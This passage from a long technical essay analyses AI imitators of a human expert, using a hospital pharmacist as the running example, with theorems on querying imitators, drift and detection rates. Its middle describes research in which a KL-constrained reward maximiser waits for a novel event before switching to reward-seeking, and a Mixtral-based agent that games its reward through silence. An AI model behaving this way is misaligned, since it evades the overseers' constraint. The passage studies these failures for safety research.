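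Noise also makes the copying error hard to check. If she agrees with herself 90% of the time, a perfect copy will agree with her record 90% of the time, and an imitator with a copying error of 0.1% will score close to 89.9% at worst. An examiner would need something like 360,000 orders to tell these agreement rates apart. At her usual pace that is seven years of work, and by the end she would no longer be the person in the early part of the record. The hospital can test a snapshot for large errors, but an error rate as low as 0.1% would be largely an assumption.

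None of these studies supports a particular drift rate over months or years. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that larger changes might appear over longer periods and proposes studying them. Its participants were lay people judging hypothetical patients. A professional with rules to follow may be more consistent from week to week, but she changes her answers immediately when the rules change.

### Situations that arose after the record

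Many models fit the 50,000 recorded decisions equally well but disagree about a drug that reaches the hospital in March. One treats it like the older drug it most resembles, and another rejects anything unfamiliar. The record can't be used to choose between them because it contains no case on which they differ.

Cohen and colleagues prove a result about how much trouble this can cause when something optimises within an imitator's uncertainty. Their imitator is an idealised one that considers every program that could have produced the recorded actions. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards those that predicted the record well. The argument goes as follows:

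1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well, and some simple event that has never happened, such as an order for the March drug.
2. Write a second program that behaves exactly like the first until that event and then does whatever earns the most reward.
3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of recorded data can favour one over the other.
4. The second program is longer only by the instructions for the switch. If these take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight.
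5. So after the event, the imitator must give at least that much credence to the idea that the demonstrator now maximises reward, even if she never would.

A probability of one in a million is almost negligible for an imitator that only samples from its predictions, because it would act on this possibility about once in a million times. But suppose engineers train a reward maximiser and limit its total KL divergence from the imitator, so that it stays close to what the pharmacist would do. The maximiser can wait for the new event and then switch permanently to the reward-seeking behaviour. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, because afterwards the maximiser's behaviour counts as consistent with one of the imitator's hypotheses. The size of that increase doesn't depend on how much data the imitator had.

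More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events still to come, and it does so very slowly. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The problem is worse in one respect for a snapshot, because new events keep arriving after the record ends. The imitator gets no data on how the pharmacist responds to them, so it can't use them to discard the programs that switch.

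The same researchers looked for this effect in a real language model. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, as the imitator and trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and its total KL divergence from Mixtral couldn't exceed a fixed budget. Under the larger budget, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which the teacher wrote nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the agent a middling reward every time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged plain Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of cases.

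In theory, even the smaller budget would stop the agent from doing anything that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 22,000 conversations. The researchers find it implausible that real teachers answer a student with repeated silence that often. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often its human sources would respond with silence, and the agent exploited the error.

This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The theoretical argument requires the best strategies for getting reward to be simple in general. Silence was a simple behaviour, but the experiment didn't test whether that holds more widely. Cohen and colleagues concede this, and also that their idealised imitator is an unrealistic algorithm. The result applies as soon as someone adds a reward, but it doesn't show that a pure imitator is dangerous. If the hospital has the imitator propose a thousand treatment plans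 and keeps whichever scores best on cost, this can make a very unlikely plan up to a thousand times more likely. As the record goes further out of date each month, there are more situations in which the imitator can't rule options out, so this kind of selection has more to choose from.

### Letting the snapshot abstain

Defenders of snapshots could reply that an imitator can decline to decide when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues recommend this as the remedy for their result, using the querying imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. For each action, that imitator takes the lowest probability that any of its credible models assigns. Suppose three credible models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to the March drug approval. The lowest probability of approval is 0.2 and the lowest probability of rejection is 0.1. The imitator therefore approves with probability 0.2, rejects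 with probability 0.1 and hands the order to a human with the remaining probability of 0.7.

The advantage is a one-sided guarantee, which requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers. If she is, then with high probability she stays among the credible models and the imitator is never more likely than she is to take any given action. The imitator therefore never does anything she would certainly never do, even in a situation neither has met before. A reward maximiser that has to stay close to this imitator inherits the same protection. No practical version exists so far. The researchers suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the credible set, but they hesitate to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

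A snapshot that abstains on unfamiliar cases will keep abstaining on them, a problem the original design mostly avoids. The querying imitator learns from each answer, which allowed Cohen, Hutter and Nanda to prove that the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability must shrink towards zero. An imitator frozen on 31 December can hand over the first order for the March drug, but it can't learn from what happens next, so it hands over the hundredth order too. If a further 1% of orders fell outside the record each month, it would be handing over 24 orders a day after a year and 72 after three years.

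The hospital also needs someone to handle unfamiliar orders. Only the present pharmacist can do this, and she may have learned or forgotten things since the December snapshot. The combined system then has two targets, the snapshot for familiar orders and the present pharmacist for unfamiliar ones. If the engineers let the imitator learn from her answers, she will have fewer orders to handle, but the imitator will no longer copy her only as she was in December.

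Abstaining also doesn't help when the person would now answer an old question differently. All the credible models predict that the pharmacist as recorded in December would approve the July anticoagulant order, so the imitator approves it without consulting anyone.

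## Can a copy made at one date go on learning as the person would?

A frozen learner would reject the July anticoagulant order. It would read the hospital's June notice about patients with weak kidneys and change its decisions, because the December pharmacist would have changed hers after reading it. If someone can build a frozen learner, the hospital would get much of the benefit of an up-to-date pharmacist without consulting her after December.

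The obvious way to try is to train a language model on her record, fix its *weights* (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and let it read the growing history before each decision. Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that an imitator of this kind can't keep up with a person for long. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A person learns by changing her brain, and over the years each change builds on earlier ones.
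2. A network with fixed weights can't change in that way. Only its *activations* vary, the temporary numbers it computes from the text in front of it.
3. To act as she would after years of learning, the network must reproduce the result of all those changes in its activations.
4. The only practical way to know where a large learning process ends up after millions of steps is to run the millions of steps, with weights that really change.
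5. An engineer who does that is running a learning algorithm, not an imitator.

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, is trained on this program's play as it improves at Breakout over a million steps, starting from random moves. Engineers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play ten million more moves. Byrnes expects that it won't find strategies far better than any in its training data, though the original program might.

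He doesn't think this is impossible in principle. An imitator that considered every possible program, like the idealised one in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, would eventually settle on the deep Q network and run it. Real training searches only the functions a transformer with fixed weights can compute, and ends at whichever comes closest.

He also makes an exception for short stretches of learning, because a network can use its activations to imitate a few steps of weight changes. He thinks language models are good at imitating an ordinary man called Joe, both as he is today and as he would be after a month of introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. They can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, or at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field that is missing from the training data.

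Much of what a pharmacist learns in a year seems to be the easy kind of learning. A lower dose limit changes her decisions but not the concepts she uses to make them, and the medical text a model is trained on includes many similar notices. The argument is more worrying for a frozen learner that has to last fifteen years, because her profession may come to think about drugs in ways that nobody had thought of in December.

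### Can text replace changes to the weights?

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to separate remembering text from learning. Engineers train a language model only on text from before anyone had invented linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. They then give it linear algebra textbooks without changing its weights. He predicts that it will fail on tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, and that it won't be able to develop the subject further.

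His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. Nobody can follow a sentence about eigenvectors without already knowing something about matrix multiplication. A student can study for weeks or months until sentences that meant nothing to her become easy, but the model has to read every sentence with the weights it started with. It also has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones, so one pass through a 100-layer network allows only about 100 steps that build on each other.

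Readers of the post replied that each word a model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass, so the first layer can build on what the last layer produced. While writing 10,000 words, the same 100 layers could carry out about a million dependent steps. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices, then use it to work out eigenvectors. It also keeps the numbers it computed for each earlier word, and one reader argued that these can serve much the same function as updated weights.

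Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are like more pages of a textbook, which it has to make sense of from scratch on each pass, in the same number of layers. A student can use her notes because her brain changed while she was writing them, and the same notes wouldn't help her earlier self much. The same reader wasn't persuaded and argued that training could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several of them, and to notice when one has failed. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that ordinary training on text might not produce the skill.

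I think the reply rules out an impossibility proof, since writing removes the limit on serial steps. But it doesn't show that any model can write notes good enough to replace years of study.

The nearest thing to a real test appeared a month after the post, when Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) published *Introducing talkie*. It describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931, which makes it a kind of snapshot dated 31 December 1930. They showed models of this type a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, a model turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by replacing a plus sign with a minus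 sign.

This is what Byrnes would predict, but it is weak evidence. The largest model has only 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the models were given a few examples rather than a textbook. Levine and colleagues also report slow but steady improvement as the models get bigger. In Byrnes's favor, some later text got past their filter, including information about the United Nations, and some about computers may have too.

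Other researchers have trained transformers on recordings of programs as they learned, and report that the transformers picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes suspects that they picked up only the good strategies in the recordings. Similarly, someone who watches a friend struggle for an hour to beat a video game can then beat it in five minutes without having become a better learner. To test this, he suggests ending the recordings well before the recorded program reaches its best performance, then checking whether the transformer overtakes that program.

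One reader reported a small, related success with a network he trained to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. He trained it over 50 choices, and it continued to learn up to the 100th. But the rule uses only the number of times each machine has been tried and what each has paid, so the network's activations need to store little information.

### Writing new text into the weights

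If fixed weights are the problem, engineers could let the weights change. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads a document and, in less than a second, produces a small set of extra weights for a language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its input. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text. The model could normally read about 8,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but with the extra weights it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it reached 82.5% of the score that the same model got with the passage in its input.

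Two papers from October 2026 extend the method. *Internalizer* (2026) applies it to a model with 284 billion parameters. When the model reproduced unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, its first guess at the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 points better than without the extra weights. The paper presents this as a basis for further work, not a finished model. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports a system that answers questions about documents better than earlier systems but worse than a model that can see the full text.

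An imitator could store the June dose notice in its weights quickly and with little computation. That doesn't answer the linear algebra objection, because Charakorn and colleagues train the extra weights to make the model respond as it would with the document in view. If a model can't understand a textbook while reading it, extra weights that reproduce its response won't make it understand either. Byrnes says this work isn't what he calls real continual learning. He would accept a system that keeps updating its own weights as a genuine learning algorithm, but he doubts that language models can acquire new concepts that way.

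A frozen learner would also have to absorb one event after another for years. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains models on twenty facts in sequence and tests whether they can still use the earlier ones. The models were better at applying a new fact to unseen questions when they trained on varied examples than when they trained on strict repetition. The pharmacist, by contrast, may change how she handles a drug pair after just one patient bleeds.

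None of these experiments compares the model's learning with a particular person's. A model could remember every detail of the bleed and still become much more cautious than she would, or not cautious enough.

### Searching for the way she learns

Cole Wyeth, who argued with Byrnes in a comment thread, agrees that reading text with fixed weights probably isn't enough, but he objects to the last step of the argument. He suggests that engineers could write down a large family of learning algorithms, each with its own rule for changing its weights, and use imitation to find the one that behaves most like the person. They would then run that algorithm, which would go on learning by changing its own weights. Wyeth, who wants such a learner as part of a larger alignment plan, adds that it could be a weaker learner than the system that searched for it.

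Byrnes accepts this in principle, if the engineers have such a family, if human learning belongs to it, and if they can find the member that matches Joe. He leaves open whether those conditions are plausible. If they hold, he asks why anyone would need Wyeth's larger plan, since they could run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed to work on AI safety. His post gives a reason to doubt that the search is feasible, which is that engineers have to run each candidate for a long time to test it. Even ambitious published searches have covered spaces of only about 100 bits, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code.

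Whether the result still counts as an imitator matters little to the hospital. A frozen learner includes the way the person learns, so it should run her learning algorithm. This again requires the realizability assumption, which is more demanding here because the family of models must contain her way of learning as well as her present habits.

Her record may not be enough to show how she learns. If she approves 95% of orders, each decision carries at most about 0.29 bits of information on average, so 50,000 decisions carry at most about 14,300 bits, or less than two kilobytes. Most of that concerns which orders she rejects, and only a small part can show how her decisions change after a bleed or a new notice. Engineers would have to get the rest from general knowledge of how people learn, which is still limited. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) notes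 that earlier robotics research assumed a particular learning rule, such as Bayesian updating. It describes an attempt to infer from data how people's goals and understanding change, which is a much harder problem that its method solves only approximately.

### What a learning demonstrator reveals

Changes in behaviour can be very informative, though. Giles and Chan show this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, a 2020 workshop paper. They represent a learner by a function that turns her current parameters into a policy and a rule that updates those parameters after each attempt at a task. An observer who knows the rule can work out how she would have changed under each possible set of preferences and compare this with what she did. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who discover their preferences as they choose, but only for repeated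 choices among a fixed set of options.

The simplest example in Giles and Chan's paper has two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with some probability the machine swaps them. An observer wants to know which fruit a person prefers. If the person already understands the machine, the observer can infer her preference from the button she chooses, as long as swaps are rare. If the machine swaps the fruit half the time, it makes no difference which button she presses, so the observer can't infer anything from her choice.

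The first choice of a person who is still learning reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers, because she doesn't know what the buttons do. Suppose she presses A and gets an apple. She becomes more likely to press A again if she prefers apples, and more likely to switch if she prefers bananas. Her second choice is evidence about her preference, and it is equally good evidence however often the machine swaps the fruit. When swaps are rare, a person who already understands the machine reveals more about her preference than the learner does.

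Two pharmacists who both approve a drug pair throughout a year in which no patient bleeds would have similar records. If a patient then bleeds and only one of them becomes stricter, the change reveals a difference between them that their earlier decisions couldn't.

In Giles and Chan's simulations of a small grid world, modeling a learner as a learner helped even when some details were wrong. There were 25 possible sets of preferences, so an observer who guessed would give the true set a probability of 4%. An observer who treated a learner as unchanging did barely better than that after 181 demonstrations, and one who treated an unchanging demonstrator as a learner did about as badly. The results were usually much better when the observer knew the type of learning rule but had one parameter wrong. When the parameter's true value was 0.5, any assumed value from 0 to 0.8 gave the correct preferences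 a probability of at least 20%. The advantage mostly disappeared with the most inaccurate values.

This gives Wyeth's proposal some support, because an approximately correct learning rule may be good enough. The hospital also has a practical reason to keep the record in chronological order and log outcomes, since shuffled decisions would hide how she responded to events. However, all the demonstrators were simulations with simple learning rules, and Giles and Chan say it remains to be seen whether their model suits people. They also told the observer the type of learning rule in advance. Wyeth needs the observer to infer the rule from a family of rules, which they leave for later work.

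Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that some assumption about how the person learns is unavoidable. If an observer knows only that her average result approaches that of the best available strategy over time, the observer can do almost as well as she does by copying her latest action in each situation. But the observer can't in general tell how she values the alternatives, because someone who always picks the same option might love it or be indifferent. If her choices are also noisy in a known way and her estimates of value approach the truth, the observer's average error in inferring her preferences can shrink towards zero.

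In both papers, the learner has fixed preferences and gets better at satisfying them. That describes a pharmacist who is finding out which doses work, but not one who cares more about sparing patients pain after her husband's death. If an engineer fits such a model to her record, the change in her values will show up as progress towards what she wanted all along.

### One starting point, many later people

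Suppose two hospitals each install a perfect frozen learner of the December pharmacist. Each patient on the drug pair has a 1 in 200 chance of bleeding. After each hospital has treated 100 such patients, the chance that exactly one of the copies has observed a bleed is about 48%. By the earlier figures, that copy now approves the pair four times in ten, while the other still approves it nine times in ten. The gap may persist, because the stricter copy approves the pair less often and so observes fewer patients taking it safely.

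Neither copy has made an error, since each does what the December pharmacist would have done after the same events. But the reviewers who decided to trust her in December knew only one person, and after ten years a thousand hospitals would be running a thousand different successors to her. The hospitals could keep the copies identical by pooling everything the copies see, but that combined experience would soon exceed what any person could gather in a career.

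Wyeth himself doubts that anyone could faithfully imitate a human for 1,000 years, and says that "it's not even clear what the right answer is", because no human has lived that long. A copy that runs at 100 times normal speed would reach that point in ten years. To say what the pharmacist would do after 1,000 years, the engineers would have to decide whether she ages, how much she forgets and whether she ever gets tired of checking prescriptions.

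A safety argument might not need a single right answer if every reasonable continuation of her life avoids disaster. We have some evidence for this over forty years, since many people who started out as decent and competent professionals have had long careers. We have no comparable evidence for 1,000 years.

### What the December tests still cover

The hospital's tests from before installation become a less reliable guide to the imitator's behavior well before then. If the imitator learns by reading, its weights stay the same, but its decisions depend on a history that grows by 50,000 orders a year, none of which the testers saw. If it learns by changing its weights, the hospital is also no longer running the model it tested.

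*In-Cell Learning* (2026) offers a partial remedy for the changed file. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of a few values, so a small range of numbers rounds to each value. The method stores new knowledge by changing weights only within those ranges, so rounding them again gives back the released file exactly. It stored between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts in published models. The update is a separate file that engineers can remove. An accident investigator could therefore confirm which model the hospital had started with and undo what the model had learned since. But the update is meant to change the model's answers, so the December test results don't automatically apply to the updated model.

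The hospital could test how the imitator learns as well as what it decides. For example, engineers could build it from the pharmacist's decisions between January and June, feed it the events of July to December in order, and compare its decisions with hers. This test would catch an imitator that overreacts to a single bleed. It wouldn't always show why the two disagree, since the pharmacist's own judgment may also have drifted. It also covers only six months of learning, and testing five years would need a longer record.

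Staged events allow only a few more tests. Engineers can show the imitator an invented report of a bleed, note its response and then restore the saved version, but the pharmacist will remember each report when they show her the next one.

The record also ends before the hospital starts using the imitator. It can show how she responds to a bleed or a dose notice, but it contains no case in which she spent months watching a program approve orders in her place. A frozen learner will read a history full of such approvals from its first day in use, and the hospital can't check its response to them against anything she did.

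## Following the person as they change

The hospital can hand the pharmacist some of the orders and see what she does, so it doesn't have to predict how she will respond to next year's events. Her answers reflect everything that has happened to her, including both a bleed in the records and a course that nobody logged. An imitator that keeps querying her can therefore follow the tracked target without a theory of how she learns.

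But the hospital installed the imitator to take over most of her work, so it can't refer every order to her. It learns about her only from the orders it does refer, so even an imitator meant to follow her can fall behind.

### When the imitator queries

Most theory of imitation learning assumes a world that restarts, like a learner driver who gets a new car after every crash. A hospital can't restart a patient. Cohen and colleagues designed their querying imitator for a world that never resets, and present their results as the first formal ones for that setting. It works like this:

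1. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, which may be infinitely long. Each model π gets a positive prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1.
2. After each query, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Steps that the imitator handled itself don't change the weights.
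3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a *top set*. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The engineers choose α, a small positive number.
4. It then acts or queries as it did with the March drug, taking each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives and querying with the remainder, written θ here.

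Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The fourth drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

A smaller α keeps more unlikely models in the set and makes the imitator more cautious. In the travel agent example, α was 10⁻¹⁴ and the list held about half a million models. After 1,000 steps of one run, the best-supported model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.222. The imitator made it with probability only 0.111, because of a rival model with about a four-millionth of the weight.

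Each run had about 487 queries, or about 4% of the clients' requests, because on average only three steps in eight contain a request. The clients stayed, though each would have quit once the recommendations fitted some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. But the agent's habits and the clients' tastes never changed, so the runs don't test whether the imitator can follow someone who changes.

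### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees all assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is on the list of candidate policies. Here w is that policy's prior weight and |A| is the number of possible actions.

Theorem 1 puts a number on the finite sum of cubed query probabilities mentioned earlier. Its expected value is at most

S = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Queries become rarer, but there can still be infinitely many of them.

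By Theorem 2, the probability that the true model never drops out of the top set is at least 1 − α/w. The engineers therefore need to set α well below w, but they can only estimate w because they don't know which model is true.

Theorem 3 bounds the imitator's copying error, which at each step is the sum over all actions of the gaps between its probability and the demonstrator's. If the true model never drops out of the top set, the expected sum of the cubed errors over all time is at most S/(1 − α/w), so the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

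Theorem 5 is about bad events, and it needs the fairness condition as well. Take an event that would have probability p in the first t steps if the demonstrator made every decision. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²S / [ln(t²S/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S)^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly.

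The pharmacist example shows how loose the bounds are. Suppose she has two actions, her true model has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and α is 1 in 100,000. By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the top set forever with at least 99% probability, which is useful. The bound in Theorem 1 is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. At 50,000 orders a year, the imitator could query every order for almost a quadrillion years without exceeding it. For a year of orders, the bound in Theorem 5 falls below 1 only if the event's probability when she decides is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of two billion. If she would certainly never cause the event, the bound is zero.

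The proof of Theorem 5 shows that the looseness comes from compounding. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator and its queries together are at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator alone to produce a given action. With a query probability of 1%, that guarantee is tight for a single order, but over 50,000 orders the factor grows to 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁶.

These are worst-case figures. In the toy example, the imitator made only 487 queries, while the bound in Theorem 1 was about 2 × 10⁵⁰, assuming all the models started with equal weight. Cohen and colleagues call the poor dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. The theorems establish that the imitator eventually matches a demonstrator on its list, but they don't guarantee that this happens within the length of a person's career.

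### The price of a late change

A model on the list can use the whole history, so it can describe a person who changes. For example, it could give the pharmacist a 90% chance of approving a drug pair up to order 731,402 and a 20% chance after that. The model needs to include the right order number, but not the course that changed her mind. The theorems cover any change, sudden or gradual, that some model on the list describes.

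Such a model starts with very little weight, though. Cohen and colleagues suggest a list of computer programs in which each extra bit of length halves the prior weight. The cost of one change can then be calculated:

- Picking out one step among 2²⁰, or about a million, takes 20 bits. That many orders would take the pharmacist 21 years.
- The true model's prior weight is therefore about a million times smaller than it would be without the change.
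- The bounds are "effectively quartic" in 1/w, as the paper puts it, because they contain α⁻³ as well as 1/w, and α has to shrink along with w.
- A factor of 2²⁰ in 1/w therefore multiplies the bound by 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴.

A second change on an unrelated date would multiply it by roughly 10²⁴ again, and describing what she does after each change takes more bits.

Cohen and colleagues informally suggest dealing with low prior weights by starting with a long run of queries, which shifts weight from models that predict badly to the true one. This works if most of the other models make different predictions from the true model early on. Models that differ only in the date of a future change make the same predictions until one of the dates arrives. A year of queries would rule out the 50,000 possible dates in that year and leave about a million others, each with only 5% more weight than before.

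In practice, the low weight forces a choice of α. Suppose the engineers make α small enough to keep all the models with different change dates in the top set. Then at every order, some model in the set has the pharmacist changing at that order. For the drug pair above, the lowest probability of approval in the set is 0.2 and the lowest probability of rejection is 0.1, so the imitator hands 70% of these orders to her. Her answers rule out the dates that have passed, but the next date is always still in the set, so the querying continues at that rate for the full million orders. If the list contains similar models for every drug, she ends up deciding most orders herself.

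If the engineers choose a larger α, the imitator excludes the models with a change date and queries the person less often, but it no longer allows for the change. No fixed α covers every possible date, because the weights have to add up to 1 and the models with very late dates must therefore have very small weights. Until she actually changes, those weights can't rise relative to the weight of a model in which she never changes.

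Treating change as random gives a shorter description. A short program could give the pharmacist a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing on any day and estimate her present habits from her latest answers. It doesn't have to specify the date of a change, so it doesn't need the 20 bits. But the imitator then copies a forecast of her, and the querying rule can miss uncertainty about whether she has changed. Suppose every model in the top set gives approval a probability of 0.55, because each puts even odds on her still approving 90% of orders or having dropped to 20%. Since the models all give the same probability, the imitator doesn't query. It approves 55% of the orders without finding out whether she has changed.

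### How a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the engineers chose an α that is too large to cover the course she takes in May. By April, all the models in the top set predict that she approves the drug pair nine times in ten, and the imitator has almost stopped querying about it. After the course she would approve it two times in ten. The imitator keeps approving it nine times in ten, and only her answer to a query about that pair could correct it. Theorem 2 does not rule this out, because the probability it guarantees, 1 − α/w, is negative when w is smaller than α.

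Queries alone might not correct the imitator quickly, either. If the top set contains only models in which she never changes, her old answers count as much as her new ones. Suppose the imitator has 5,000 old answers about some type of order, and she rejected the order in 10% of them. Over the following year it gets 500 new answers, and she rejects the order in 30% of those. Its estimate of her rejection rate rises to just 11.8%.

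A related problem affects systems that give each case to either a person or a classifier, depending on which is more likely to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that such a system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it gives her. If it stops giving her cases because she is tired, it can't detect when she recovers. They suggest occasionally giving her a case just to gather feedback, but leave this for later work.

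### A minimum rate of queries

The hospital could set a minimum query rate, so that the imitator refers a random 1% of orders to the person however sure it is. This would mean two queries a day, and Theorem 1's guarantee that the query rate falls toward zero would no longer hold.

The time it takes to detect a change can be calculated. Suppose the pharmacist's rejection rate rises from 10% to 30%. Each of her answers then shifts the log of the odds in favour of the new rate by an average of

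0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154.

Evidence of 100 to 1 requires a total log-likelihood ratio of ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 30 queries. At two queries a day, that is 15 working days and 3,000 decisions, during which the imitator approves about 600 orders that she would now reject.

| Floor | Queries a day | Working days to detect the change | Approvals she would have rejected | Working days if the change affects 1 order in 100 |
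|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 150 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 15 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.5 | 54 | 150 |

The last column is discouraging because 1,500 working days is six years. Most real changes affect only a few kinds of order. The new anticoagulant limit was one such change, and it reversed her decision completely, so one or two answers would reveal it. But if such orders make up 1% of the total, a random 1% floor will produce an answer about one only every 50 working days. The hospital would do better to set a high floor for dangerous drugs and a low one for the rest.

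The best floor depends on how bad an unwanted approval is compared with a query to the pharmacist. Suppose one change like the rise to 30% happens each year and affects all orders. With a floor of f, the pharmacist answers 50,000f queries a year and the imitator makes about 6/f unwanted approvals. If we count each unwanted approval as one query, the total is lowest at a floor of 1.1%. If we count each as 100 queries, the best floor is 11%.

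These detection times assume that the imitator starts neutral between the old rate and the new one. If it starts with odds of a million to one against the change, the 20 bits of doubt add about 90 queries, for a total of about 120, or 60 working days at the 1% floor. That is a serious delay, but far smaller than a factor of 10²⁴. Cohen and colleagues explain the difference in general terms. Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction tend to grow with the logarithm of 1/w, while those for methods that rely on the leading models tend to grow with 1/w itself. The very large bounds in their theorems may therefore come largely from the imitator's caution and the method of proof, since one well-specified change isn't that hard to detect if the queries continue.

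### How much of the past to use

An imitator that can't list every possible change could discard old answers. It might estimate the pharmacist's approval rate from a *window*, the most recent W weeks. A short window leaves it with too few answers, and a long one includes answers from before she changed.

Suppose she answers n cases a week and her approval rate drifts by δ a week in one direction. The random error in an estimate from nW answers is at most about 1/√(nW). The average answer in the window is W/2 weeks old, so drift adds an error of δW/2. The total,

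1/√(nW) + δW/2,

is smallest when W = (δ²n)^(−1/3). With 100 answers a week and a drift of one percentage point a week, the best window is about 4.6 weeks and the error is about 0.07, or 7 points.

| Answers a week | Share of her 1,000 weekly orders | Best window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 weeks | 15 points |
| 100 | 10% | 4.6 weeks | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.2 weeks | 3 points |

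With steady drift, the error at the best window stays at 1.5 × (δ/n)^(1/3), however many years the hospital runs the system. Halving it requires querying her eight times as often. If she never drifted, the imitator could use all her answers and the error would fall towards zero. The error also grows if different kinds of order need separate estimates. Splitting the same answers equally among 27 kinds would triple the error for each.

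One point a week is very fast. If the pharmacist instead changes by half a point a month, as assumed earlier for the snapshot, and answers ten queries a week, the best window is 42 weeks and the error is about 7.3 points. The December snapshot, with its copying error of 0.1 points, takes more than 14 months to become that inaccurate. The formula overestimates random error, and for an approval rate near 90% the error is closer to 3.3 points, but the snapshot is still more accurate for about six months. So when a person changes slowly and answers few queries, an imitator that relies only on her recent answers can be a worse copy of her than an old record.

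An imitator could also fit a trend to her answers and project it forward, which would remove the error from perfectly steady drift. But this amounts to adding a model of her drift to the list, and the projection goes wrong when the drift changes direction.

### A person who settles down

Theorists who study learning over many rounds usually measure performance by *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the loss of some comparison. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, define two kinds. If the learner uses policy xₙ in round n and fₙ is that round's loss, then

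static regret = Σ fₙ(xₙ) − minₓ Σ fₙ(x), and

dynamic regret = Σ fₙ(xₙ) − Σ minₓ fₙ(x).

Static regret compares the learner with the best single policy across all rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each round, which is at least as hard to match, so static regret never exceeds dynamic regret.

Low static regret can be worthless when the person being imitated changes. Suppose the pharmacist approves a drug pair with probability 0.9 for half the year and 0.2 for the other half, and the loss is the squared gap between her probability and the imitator's. The best single policy approves with probability 0.55. An imitator that follows this policy all year has zero static regret, but it is 35 percentage points away from her on every order, so its dynamic regret is 0.1225 per order. Lee and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with low static regret that keeps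 to its lane well but is bad at avoiding collisions.

They also note that nobody can guarantee low dynamic regret in general, because the losses could change in the worst possible way each round. Their positive results are for a fixed supervisor, where the losses change only because the robot's policy affects the situations it meets. They also assume that a small change in the policy has a small effect. No such assumption limits how a pharmacist's opinions may change.

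Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, prove a result for a supervisor who does change. One of their motivating cases is a person who is still getting used to the controls of a robot. The learner gets corrections from the supervisor as she is in each round, but the researchers measure its regret against the supervisor as she is at the end. They show that

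regret against the final supervisor ≤ regret against the supervisor of each round + 4D × Σ gapᵢ,

where D is the largest possible distance between two actions and gapᵢ is the average distance between what the supervisor does in round i and what the final supervisor would do in the same situations. The inequality holds for both kinds of regret. If the gaps shrink towards zero as she settles down, their average over all the rounds does too, and the supervisor's changes stop mattering in the long run. For low dynamic regret, the theorem also needs the assumption that small changes in the policy have small effects.

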